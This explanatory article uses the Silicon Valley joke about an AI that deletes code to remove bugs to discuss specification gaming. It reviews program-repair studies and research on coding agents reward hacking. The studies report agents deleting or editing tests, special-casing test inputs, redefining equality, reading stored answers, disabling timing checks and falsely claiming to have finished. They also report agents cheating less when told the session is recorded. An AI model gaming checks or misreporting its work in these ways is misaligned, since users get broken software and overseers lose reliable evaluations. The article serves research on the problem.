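# Son of Anton: the Silicon Valley joke about an AI that removes bugs by deleting the code

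## What does Son of Anton do in the show?

Son of Anton is a fictional artificial intelligence in *Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy series that ran from 2014 to 2019. It belongs to Bertram Gilfoyle, a programmer at the startup Pied Piper. It is known mainly for a joke in which Gilfoyle sets it to remove the bugs from some software and it deletes the software. In the same episode, he asks it to find cheap hamburgers and it orders 4,000 pounds of meat. Programmers and writers on AI have since repeated the deletion joke as an example of a machine that does what someone asked for but not what they wanted.

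Mike Judge co-created *Silicon Valley*, which ran for 53 episodes over six seasons (Fortune, 2025). Its hero is Richard Hendricks, a gifted and awkward programmer who founds a company called Pied Piper around an algorithm for compressing data. By the seven-episode last season, which HBO broadcast between 27 October and 8 December 2019, Pied Piper has about 500 employees and is building PiperNet, an internet that runs across its users' phones instead of on the servers of a few large firms. Gilfoyle works there with Dinesh Chugtai, another programmer he has feuded with for years.

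What happens in the joke is usually called specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal statement of a goal without achieving what its author wanted. A closely related idea is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes the target. Suppose a call centre manager notices that her best staff close the most calls per hour, so she starts to pay everyone by calls closed. Some of them soon discover that the fastest way to close a call is to hang up. This is specification gaming, because they have met her target exactly as she wrote it. Goodhart's law applies too, because the people with the highest counts may now be the ones who hang up soonest, so she can no longer use the count to find her good staff.

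### The first episode

The AI's first job in the final season is to answer all of Dinesh's complaints so that Gilfoyle, who wrote it, doesn't have to, as The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley's final season puts Pied Piper at the top* recounts. Dinesh asks for an AI of his own so that he too can avoid dealing with people. The two programs start to interact and generate seven million emails' worth of sexist and racist remarks, and the whole Pied Piper network crashes.

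This is a runaway loop more than a case of specification gaming, because each program keeps replying to messages as it normally does and nothing prompts either one to stop. But it shows early on what kind of trouble to expect from the season, and in October the reviewer was already wondering whether the series would end with Pied Piper destroying the world.

The AI becomes much more powerful in the same episode. Richard has found out that Colin, whose online game runs on Pied Piper's network, records players' conversations through their headsets. He has Gilfoyle index the recordings with a new tool, hoping to find something about Colin to blackmail him with. The plan fails when Colin presents the results to his shareholders as a wonderful product. Morrow, in *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you're not careful*, describes this as the moment when Gilfoyle's AI combines with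 Richard's compression technology and goes from a convincing chatbot to something that can sift data on the scale of Palantir, the American data-analysis company. Morrow notes that the story then leaves the AI unused, like Chekhov's gun, until the sixth episode.

### "RussFest"

Carrie Kemper wrote that episode and Matt Ross directed it. It aired on 1 December 2019 to about 414,000 American viewers. Pied Piper has promised to supply all the infrastructure for the billionaire Russ Hanneman's desert festival, including payments for food, water and toilets, as well as a giant hologram of Hanneman. Richard hopes that a success there will win the company a deal with AT&T. AT&T has already chosen a rival, YaoNet, but Richard hides this from his staff, who are coding in shifts and sleeping on cots in the office. Morrow observes that Gilfoyle has been the character most alert to the dangers of AI,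 and mostly careful with it. Now he is short of time, so he gives Son of Anton two tasks.

Gilfoyle asks Son of Anton for cheap burgers for the office, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrive. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* attributes this to the AI's "literal interpretation" of the request. The review also mentions an employee napping on a delivery of hamburger buns, so the AI seems to have bought buns as well as beef.

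The other chore is debugging, that is, finding and fixing the errors in a program. Gilfoyle sets the AI to work on some of the company's code, and the code disappears. His explanation is the part that people quote, and the published versions of it differ. Both Morrow and the recap in MEAWW's *'Silicon Valley' Season 6 Episode 6 sees PiperNet almost fail, jeopardizing RussFest* have him begin with "It's possible that". In Morrow's version the AI "decided" on "the most efficient way" to remove the bugs; in MEAWW's it "thought" of "the best way". The way itself is the same in both, to "get rid of all the software", and in both Gilfoyle grants that this is "technically and statistically correct". He then adds that artificial neural networks are "sort of a black box", so that nobody will ever know. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a mass of numbers adjusted during training,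 not from rules that a programmer has written out, and so reading it through does not reveal why it did something.)

A fan on the discussion network Lemmy, can@sh.itjust.works, gives a third version of the line. It has "most efficient", as Morrow's does, which is slight evidence for that wording. But it omits the opening "It's possible that", which marks Gilfoyle's explanation as a guess. In the recaps, he finds the code gone, suggests why, and immediately adds that he can't check. Without the hedge and the remark about the black box, his guess reads as a statement of why Son of Anton deleted the code. The show never confirms that it did so *in order to* bring the number of bugs to zero. The deletion could as easily have been a mistake, and Gilfoyle's remark allows for that.

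It is also unclear how much code the AI deletes. Morrow says it deletes "modules", self-contained pieces of a larger program, while MEAWW says "programs". Gilfoyle speaks of "all the software", but he probably means all the software he had given the AI to debug, since Pied Piper takes PiperNet to the desert later in the same episode and could hardly do so if nothing were left of it. People who retell the joke often say that the AI deleted the company's whole codebase, and they may have got this from Gilfoyle's line.

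Neither recap gives Gilfoyle's instruction to the AI. He may have typed "debug these modules", told it to reduce a count of known errors, or asked for something else, and whether the example holds up depends heavily on which it was. The recaps also don't mention any test that the repaired code had to pass, or a backup from which the team recovered the modules. The fan on Lemmy says that Gilfoyle had given the AI permission to overwrite code, which is plausible because it could not have deleted anything otherwise. But the fan's memory is unreliable, because it has Gilfoyle speak the line while he is granting the permission, and the recaps put it after the damage.

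This is a small gag in the episode. HBO's synopsis mentions the festival, the fear of sabotage and a subplot about a rival's scam, but not Son of Anton. The A.V. Club's reviewer wrote about the burgers at the time and didn't mention the deletion. Richard, however, takes it seriously enough to ban the AI from any further work at Pied Piper.

### From the ban to the finale

The ban lasts only part of the episode. At the festival, PiperNet slows down as more people join it, and the team suspects YaoNet of sabotage. Laurie Bream, who runs YaoNet, admits to Richard that she came to spy because her own copy of the technology also fails with large numbers of users. By then, most of his engineers have learned about AT&T and walked out. Richard screams that he has wasted six years, then turns to the AI.

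Accounts of what Richard does with Son of Anton vary. In Morrow's, he asks the AI to fix the network and gives it complete access, which appals Gilfoyle, and Dinesh compares the idea to having a robot change a tyre while the car is on the freeway. The A.V. Club says Richard shuts himself away for hours to reverse-engineer Son of Anton so that he can extend his own code. According to MEAWW, he uses it to build a second AI that learns to optimise itself. These could all be descriptions of the same scene, with different amounts of technical detail. MEAWW adds that the laptop he thought was Gilfoyle's was really Dinesh's, and The A.V. Club and Eggplante's *Silicon Valley 6.6* both say he was building on a version that Dinesh had altered. The AI that rescues the festival is therefore Gilfoyle's program with changes by Dinesh and then Richard, which makes it somewhat different from the one that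 deleted the modules.

At first it looks like a catastrophe. Drones dive at the crowd, the hologram of Hanneman glitches and swells, and the power goes out. Then the system restarts, and the network runs at 160 percent of capacity and climbing. The hologram is now so tall that an AT&T executive sees it from a plane. Nobody on the team understands what they have made. Morrow recalls Gilfoyle's remark that the AI is a black box, which takes a task and returns a solution without showing what happened in between. The deletion joke prepares the audience for this by showing in advance that the AI may reach a goal by a route nobody considered, and that its owners cannot look inside it to see how.

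The warning comes true in the finale, "Exit Event", which executive producer Alec Berg wrote and directed. AT&T has signed a deal, and PiperNet is days away from launching to hundreds of millions of customers. Monica Hall, a colleague, gives Richard a framed picture of the text he sent her about the deal. He remembers typing four full stops, but the picture shows only three.

The missing dot matters because the messages were encrypted, or scrambled so that only the sender and the recipient could read them. To change the punctuation, PiperNet must have got past the encryption. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley goes big and goes home* explains that PiperNet has become so good at compression that it now compresses the contents of private texts, and it will go on learning until no form of encryption can stop it. Richard set out to build an internet that kept its users' data private, but the efficiency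 he wanted from it is about to end privacy for everybody.

Gilfoyle proposes wrecking the launch so publicly that the company can never recover, and Richard gives in. Dinesh agrees, but warns the others that he is too greedy to be trusted and tells them to revoke his access to the system so he can't undermine the plan. Gabe, an employee who doesn't know about the plan, then finds the faulty code and restores the good version, so Dinesh has to climb the tower where the launch is taking place and load the faulty code himself. PiperNet goes live and emits a tone too high for people to hear, which sends rats pouring into the streets of several cities, and the failure ends Pied Piper. The humans deal with a dangerous fault by getting rid of the software, much as Son of Anton did to them one episode earlier, except that they do it on purpose and know what they are losing. Ten years later, Richard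 teaches ethics at Stanford and has mislaid the flash drive that holds the last copy of the software.

### How the writers worked

The show's makers researched the technology industry. Judge had worked as an engineer in the 1980s and had written code, but he told Hunt (2019), in *Powering Down*, that the work had changed so much since then that neither he nor Berg knew what their characters would actually be doing. Early on, the makers met venture capitalists, toured startup incubators and visited Google several times, according to Television Academy's *A Gentleman Farmer and His Anti-Entourage*, and they hired Jonathan Dotan to devise and check the technical language. Berg told Hunt that every season they travelled to Seattle, the Bay Area and Palo Alto to ask what the latest thing was, and that one year everybody they met answered "crypto".

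Dotan, who was also a producer on the show and a lecturer at Stanford, came to lead a group of consultants who read the scripts, sent back notes and watched rough and later cuts of the episodes. In *Art Imitates Life in HBO's 'Silicon Valley'* (Barrett, 2019), Dotan said the lines needed such care because they had to win over the technologists themselves. Berg was more relaxed about the jargon, comparing it to the talk in a medical drama, which viewers will follow without understanding so long as it has some emotion attached.

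One of Dotan's notes was about a scene in "RussFest" in which Richard, half out of his mind, talks about what he has done with Gilfoyle's AI. Judge had cut much of the scene, and Dotan emailed to say that one line had to go back in: "Fuck gradient descent!" Judge restored it. Gradient descent, a term few viewers can have known, is the standard method of training a neural network, in which a computer makes repeated small changes to the network's numbers to reduce its error.

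The ending changed late. For a few years, Berg said, the plan was for Richard to give away his invention as free, open-source code. Then, according to Judge, the writers heard about something that made him think "Oh man, that's the ending." The printed interview describes it as AI powerful enough to break encryption, but the magazine added those words in brackets, so it is unclear exactly what Judge had heard or from whom. The rats came from a story told by Todd Silverstein, another consultant, whose downstairs neighbour's ultrasonic pest repeller had driven vermin up into his flat. When he told the writers about it, one of them, Sarah Walker, saw that it would suit a company named Pied Piper.

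Judge and Berg also told Hunt where other jokes came from. They had seen a wearable chair in a real office, and the absurdly narrow car in the pilot was a real car. Looking back in The Ankler's *'Silicon Valley' Creators* (2026), they called themselves "incredibly intentional" about making startup life plausible. The deletion joke may also have begun as a true story that an engineer told them on one of those trips, but neither man gave a source for it in his interview with Hunt, and Dotan gave none in his conversation with Barrett.

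## Is deleting the code really specification gaming?

Deleting the code is specification gaming if Gilfoyle's guess about why the AI did it is right. He wanted working software and lost it, so the AI failed to do what he wanted. We don't know whether it did what he literally asked, because we don't know his instruction. People who retell the joke usually assume that he told it to leave as few bugs as possible, which deleting all the code would achieve.

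### Forty bugs

Suppose a program has 40 bugs, and the AI's objective is to minimise the number that remain. A careful repair fixes 35 and leaves 5. Deleting the program leaves 0, because there is no code left to contain a bug, so deletion beats any repair that leaves even one. A perfect repair would tie with deletion but take far more work, so it makes sense that Gilfoyle calls deletion the "most efficient" way to get rid of the bugs and not the only way.

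Deleting the code is a degenerate solution, one that scores well only because it is empty or trivial. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give an example from robotics in *Specification gaming*. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. To rule this out, the researchers would also have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget because a person stacking blocks wouldn't need to be told them.

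A bug count is especially easy to satisfy with an empty program. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, Lampson (2020) divides a program's specification into "safety", which covers what the program may do (or equivalently, what bad things must never happen), and "liveness", which covers what it must do. "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec", he writes. Counting bugs is like having only the safety part, so the objective also needs to include something the program must do.

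Suppose the program has a test suite of 200 automatic checks, and the AI now earns *w* points for each passing test and loses one point for each remaining bug. The repaired program passes all 200 tests because none of them catches its five remaining bugs, so it scores 200*w* − 5. The empty program passes none and scores 0. Repair therefore scores higher than deletion when *w* is greater than 0.025, or one fortieth of the penalty for a bug.

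The AI has another loophole if three of the five remaining bugs are in code that no test runs. It can repair the program and then delete that code. The program still passes 200 tests but has two bugs instead of five, so it scores 200*w* − 2, three points more than repair alone at any value of *w*. Raising the reward for tests, which closed the first loophole, therefore doesn't close this one; the untested code needs tests. With ten more tests, all of which the repaired program passes, repair scores 210*w* − 5 and the partial deletion still scores 200*w* − 2. Repair then wins only if *w* is greater than 0.3, twelve times the earlier threshold.

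It isn't clear that the partial deletion is gaming. If the untested code belonged to a feature that the company had abandoned, a good engineer would have deleted it too. If it issued customers' refunds, deleting it would be a smaller version of what happens in the joke. The score would be the same either way. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about surprising solutions. They place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished experts at the board game Go and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. The difference is whether the specification captured what people wanted, which can't be determined from the system's behaviour alone.

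### "Technically and statistically correct"

Gilfoyle's verdict on the deletion is true for a plain count of bugs, but it is less clear what is statistical about it. Programmers often compare programs of different sizes by their bugs per line. If the invented program has 10,000 lines, it starts with 4 bugs per thousand lines, and the careful repair reduces that to 0.5. Deletion leaves zero bugs in zero lines, and zero divided by zero has no value, so this measure can't rank deletion at all. Deleting half the lines at random wouldn't help, since about half the bugs would go with them and the rate would stay about the same.

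An objective of few bugs per line doesn't rule the joke out, because the AI could delete everything except one correct line. The program would then have zero bugs per line, but it would be just as useless as if the AI had deleted all the code.

"Technically" is also open to dispute, because it treats a bug as a flaw in the text of a program. For somebody using the software, a bug is more likely to be anything the program should do and doesn't, so every feature lost in the deletion would count as a bug. Lampson quotes Gary McGraw, an expert on software security: "Without a specification, a system cannot be wrong, it can only be surprising." Gilfoyle can call the deletion correct only if nobody has written down what the modules were for.

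### The burgers and the finale

The burgers look like the same joke. At a quarter of a pound each, 4,000 pounds of beef makes 16,000 patties, or 32 for each of Pied Piper's 500 or so employees. If raw beef costs $2 a pound in bulk and a restaurant charges $5 for a cooked burger, the AI paid 50 cents a patty, a tenth of the restaurant's price, but spent $8,000 in total. A restaurant burger for each of the 500 employees would have cost $2,500. "Cheap" can refer to the price per patty or the total bill, and the order with the lowest price per patty may also have the highest bill of any option.

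Gilfoyle's request, as the recaps describe it, left out how many burgers he wanted, whether they should be cooked and how much he was willing to spend. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) has terms that help describe these omissions. The "ideal specification" is everything the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room within a certain time and without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the stand-in that the designer gives the machine, and the "revealed specification" is what the machine does. Gilfoyle's ideal specification was presumably a hot lunch for the people in the office, but he passed on only a small part of it.

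The burgers are not a degenerate solution, however, because two tons of beef is neither empty nor trivial. If Gilfoyle had asked for the lowest possible bill, the AI could have ordered nothing and spent $0, which would be equivalent to deleting the code. It is also doubtful that the AI met the literal request. Morrow writes that the burgers were for lunch, and if Gilfoyle told the AI so, raw patties don't qualify and the order was a mistake rather than specification gaming.

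The finale is different again, because the harm is a side effect of a network that works. Morrow, in *‘Silicon Valley’ cracks its last jokes*, describes PiperNet as "too good": to optimise itself, it begins to break encryption, which threatens banks, power grids and nuclear weapons. The network does the job Richard built it for better than he had hoped. He would gladly keep it if he could remove the harm, whereas deleting the code leaves Gilfoyle with nothing he can use.

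What Richard built still differs from what he wanted. If a robot's ideal specification includes an intact mug, a private internet's surely includes intact encryption. In this broad sense, all three stories involve missing conditions, but some are easier to notice than others. Rudner and Toner write that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious before a system is put into use, and that policymakers should worry more about subtle ones that appear only over a long time or at a large scale. The missing modules and the mountain of beef are simple problems of this sort, but PiperNet's fault is a subtle one, and Richard discovers it days before the launch only because he remembers how many full stops he typed.

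### If Gilfoyle is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that Gilfoyle's guess is right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, warns against automatically blaming the objective when a system fails. The cause may also be what the system learned, how it carried out the task, or a combination of these. An incomplete specification doesn't prove that the objective was at fault either, since whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available to the system. "Debug these modules" would have been harmless if given to an AI that could only suggest changes.

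Son of Anton may have misread the request. If Gilfoyle typed something like "clear the bugs out of these modules", it may have emptied the modules without trying to raise a score. Or it may have lost the code through incompetence. A program that replaces a file can delete the old version before it saves the new one, and if it crashes in between, both are gone.

Son of Anton may also have learned the wrong goal in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Son of Anton could similarly have trained on programs whose faulty parts were never needed, so deleting them was always the right repair. It would then go on to delete faulty parts that people needed, even if Gilfoyle's instruction was sound.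 Langosco and colleagues distinguished this kind of failure, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, from incompetence in a 2022 paper discussed in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Who is to blame depends on which explanation is right. Morrow asks whether the AI is really at fault for not solving the problem as a human would have. If this was specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues would blame a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the AI's learning algorithm, which would make it largely Gilfoyle's fault. But Morrow assumes that the AI did solve the problem in some sense, which isn't true if it crashed while saving a file.

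Most standard examples of specification gaming are easier to classify because they take skill. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly, hitting the same green blocks for points. It had to steer well to do that, so nobody would mistake its behavior for clumsiness, whereas even a broken script can delete a file.

Gilfoyle could still learn a good deal if he had a backup of the modules, but the best evidence would be the instruction the AI was given and whatever score it was trying to improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. The deletion meets the first condition, but nobody can judge the second without knowing how, or whether, the AI's work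 was scored.

He could also restore the modules and run the same job twenty times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). The share of error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence", which runs from 0, when it always goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no pattern. If Son of Anton deleted the modules in all twenty runs, its incoherence would be 0, and a random slip would be an unlikely explanation. If it deleted them twice, scrambled them five times and repaired them in the other thirteen, incompetence would be the most likely explanation. The test isn't perfect, because a fault in how the AI saves files could also erase the modules every time.

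Next, he could change the objective to one point for each passing test. In the invented example, repair would then score 195 and deletion 0. An AI that deleted the code to raise its score should now repair it instead. One that had learned in training to remove faulty parts would probably keep deleting, much as the agent in the coin experiment kept going to where the coin used to be.

If Son of Anton deleted the code because it misread its instructions, it should stop once Gilfoyle plainly forbids deletion. If it then emptied every file instead, that would look much more like gaming, or like a wrong goal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried such prohibitions on real models and found that they usually reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. They also tested a task where models had to summarise an article from an empty file. Telling the models to skip anything they couldn't solve cut the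 rate of made-up answers to below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. If Son of Anton left the hardest modules alone after a similar instruction, it had probably been deleting what it could not repair.

Finally, he could give his exact instruction to someone else, such as Dinesh. If Dinesh repaired the modules, it would be harder to argue that the wording was at fault. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend their tasks. They concede that some may have been ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model rarely cheated, which suggests that those tasks were clear enough.

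None of these checks requires looking inside the neural network, so Gilfoyle gives up too soon when he says nobody will ever know. The checks might not make him certain, but they could rule out some explanations. He never gets to try them, because Richard bans the AI and the festival is about to start.

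## Do real programs remove bugs by removing code?

Real programs were removing bugs by deleting code at least seven years before "RussFest" aired. They mostly deleted a line or a block at a time, and the results passed the tests because no test covered the deleted code. Newer coding agents (AI models that can edit, run and delete files) more often leave the code in place and cheat on the tests instead.

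### How GenProg looks for a repair

GenProg is an automated program repair system. It uses a search modelled on evolution to find changes that make a faulty program pass its tests (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, *GenProg*, 2012). The user supplies the program, a test that it fails because of the bug, and some tests that it already passes. GenProg runs all the tests and records which statements, or single instructions, each one runs. It treats the statements that run only in the failing test as the most likely sources of the bug.

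GenProg then makes many altered copies of the program. Each alteration deletes a suspect statement, inserts another statement after it, or swaps it with another. GenProg copies the statements it inserts from elsewhere in the same program rather than writing new code, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another. Copies that pass more tests are more likely to survive, and GenProg recombines and alters the survivors until one passes every test or time runs out.

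The researchers saw the danger of deleting code. Their main example is a small web server that an attacker can crash with a malformed POST request, the type a browser sends when someone submits a form. If the only test is whether the attack crashes the server, a server that ignores every request will pass. They therefore add a test that fetches a page and compares it with the correct one, and GenProg finds a real repair by copying a length check from another part of the server. But fetching a page doesn't involve a POST request, so a server with all its POST-handling code deleted would pass both tests. Le Goues and colleagues say they use more tests than these two in practice.

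Deletions are also much easier to find than other repairs. GenProg is equally likely to delete, insert or swap statements. In a program of 10,000 statements, once it has picked a statement to alter, it has a one in three chance of deleting that statement but only a one in 30,000 chance of making any particular insertion.

The system became famous for a larger trial. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reports in its subtitle that the system fixed 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

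### What the patches did

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test they had supposedly passed. Many of the test scripts didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests itself ran on the patched copy of PHP, and the system could count a crash as a pass.

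That left 110 "plausible" patches, which gave the right output on every test. Of these, 104 had the same effect as deleting one line or block of code, or as adding one instruction to stop early. Only five patches, for two of the 105 bugs, were correct.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, makes a function return early, or makes a condition always true or always false. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems, AE and RSRepair, which searches at random.

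| System | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Kali, which could only remove code, did at least as well as the systems that could also add it. Deleting code is occasionally the right repair. Kali fixed three bugs correctly, and for two of them the human developers had also just deleted a condition. Its patches for the other 24 bugs passed the tests but were wrong.

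The usual reason was that only one test used a feature, and that test exposed the bug. Removing the feature removed the failure without making any other test fail. This is the untested-code loophole from the earlier example of the 200 tests. One such patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, a faulty safety check sometimes rejected harmless input. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

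Better tests ruled out the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. GenProg could produce few correct repairs because it could only rearrange existing code. The scoring also gave it little guidance. Most of the programs initially failed only one test, so a partial repair that still failed that test scored no better than the original program.

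Le Goues and colleagues had concluded from 16 earlier repairs that GenProg did not seriously degrade the programs it patched, but Qi and colleagues found otherwise on the larger set. GenProg's own developers had chosen that set, so it was unlikely to be biased against their tool. However, 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, and Qi and colleagues expected deletion to succeed less often where the tests were more thorough. In 2019, the year of "RussFest", an early GenProg paper won a Most Influential Paper award at a leading software engineering conference. Langdon's bibliography lists the award beside slides titled "It does what you say, not what you mean".

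### Empty lists and missing answers

GenProg also produced a fix closer to complete deletion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs. The researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program passed. This is the same kind of degenerate solution as Son of Anton's, and the missing condition, that the output should contain the numbers that went in, is just as obvious afterwards.

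In another experiment, programs scored well if their output closely matched the correct answers, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every competing program a perfect score.

Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so we can't tell from them how often such things happen. The anecdotes also end better than the trial by Qi and colleagues, since changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working programs. But the deleted answer files show a second way to make a bug appear fixed, which is to leave the code alone and tamper with whatever checks it.

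### Coding agents and impossible tests

This second way suits a modern coding agent better. If its job is to make all the tests pass, it could delete or rewrite a failing test, whereas deleting the program would make the tests fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a developer who complained that an AI assistant faced with failing tests "just casually deleted my test file".

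To measure how often agents cheat, the researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (problems in real software projects), and made them impossible to do honestly. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. For example, one puzzle requires a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy that expected a different answer. They told the agents to follow the written description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, so the ideal score was zero.

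OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off puzzles. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used more varied methods. Sometimes they wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer, which programmers call special-casing. Sometimes their code counted how often the test had called it, so that it could return a different answer for the same input the second time. They also redefined equality so that every comparison came out true.

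Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting them flag a task for a human and stop hurt performance less. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Agents cheat on solvable tasks too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested o3 on tasks in software development and AI research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and in roughly 30 percent on another, RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its code searched the computer's memory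 for the answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the part of the system needed to time the code properly.

### Have the rates fallen?

The 2026 figures show some improvement, but not a steady fall in cheating. In Anthropic's own tests on impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20 and 37.5 percent, respectively. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished, but less honest under pressure than recent ones.

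Cursor, which sells a coding tool, got less encouraging results in July when it ran models on versions of SWE-bench, first in the standard way and then under stricter conditions. Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped from 91.2 to 82.0 percent. Cursor concluded that newer and more sophisticated models cheat far more than older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same rise. At least some of this cheating involved using known fixes, so the results don't measure how often agents tamper with tests.

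The most recent figures are from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which tested three Claude models on the impossible puzzles from *ImpossibleBench* in November. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7 percent), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8 percent) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7 percent). All the cheating was on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43 percent. This looks far worse than GPT-5's 2.9 percent a year earlier, but Ghosh used more tools and different instructions. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting puzzles from 92 percent to 1 percent by changing only the prompt, a far larger difference than between any two models from successive years in these studies.

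Ghosh's agents could have edited the tests, but every cheat he found was a special case in the code. For 16 of the 55 cheats in his main study, the agent had read the tests and wrote the special case into its first attempt, before running any tests, so it wasn't reacting to repeated failure.

The Claude models of 2025 mostly cheated by tampering with tests, but those figures came from SWE-bench, where the tasks are larger. Comparing with them therefore doesn't show that agents have stopped tampering. The count also depends on how researchers define tampering. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines it as changing whatever judges the code, including tests, expected outputs and instructions to skip a test. A narrower definition would exclude one of its examples, in which an agent recalled an instruction that it didn't have to modify any tests, and so put a new test in a separate file.

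Special cases are also harder to spot than a missing test file. *SpecBench* (2026) looks for them by comparing a program's scores on tests the agent could see with its scores on tests the agent couldn't see. The gap grows as tasks become more complex, and some agents stored the visible tests' answers in a table. METR had warned that if blatant cheating disappeared, evaluators would need to look harder before concluding that the problem was solved.

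### Wouldn't a capable AI understand the request?

One objection to the joke is that an AI able to repair software would know that "remove the bugs" doesn't mean "remove the software". The objection doesn't apply to GenProg, which is guided only by a score. METR makes a similar point about the boat-racing AI that went round in circles: it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. A language model can usually explain what the user wanted, so if the objection is right, it should also do what the user wanted.

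People can know what somebody wants without being guided by it. The call centre staff knew that their manager wanted customers helped, but they hung up on them to earn their bonus.

METR tested this on o3. After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics chip, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no in all ten trials. On another task, adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The objection's prediction fails here, at least for o3. But METR grants that the model may have recognised these situations as artificial, or treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding remains a good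 explanation there.

A model that calls its plan a cheat when asked may not have judged it that way while planning. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, which often left parts of large tasks undone and claimed to have finished. It immediately admitted this when asked whether it had completed the full instructions. The article suggests that the model may have known this "at some level", but leaves open whether the knowledge was available to it as it worked.

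An experiment by Ghosh avoids this difficulty by changing what the model reads before it starts. On the same 60 puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions and 6 times when they also included the sentence "This session is recorded." That sentence contains no information about what the user wants, so it should not have reduced the cheating if Sonnet was cheating because it misunderstood the task. Sonnet could probably already tell a special case from a real solution, and the notice made it act on the difference. When the instructions directly told it not to special-case the tests, it cheated once.

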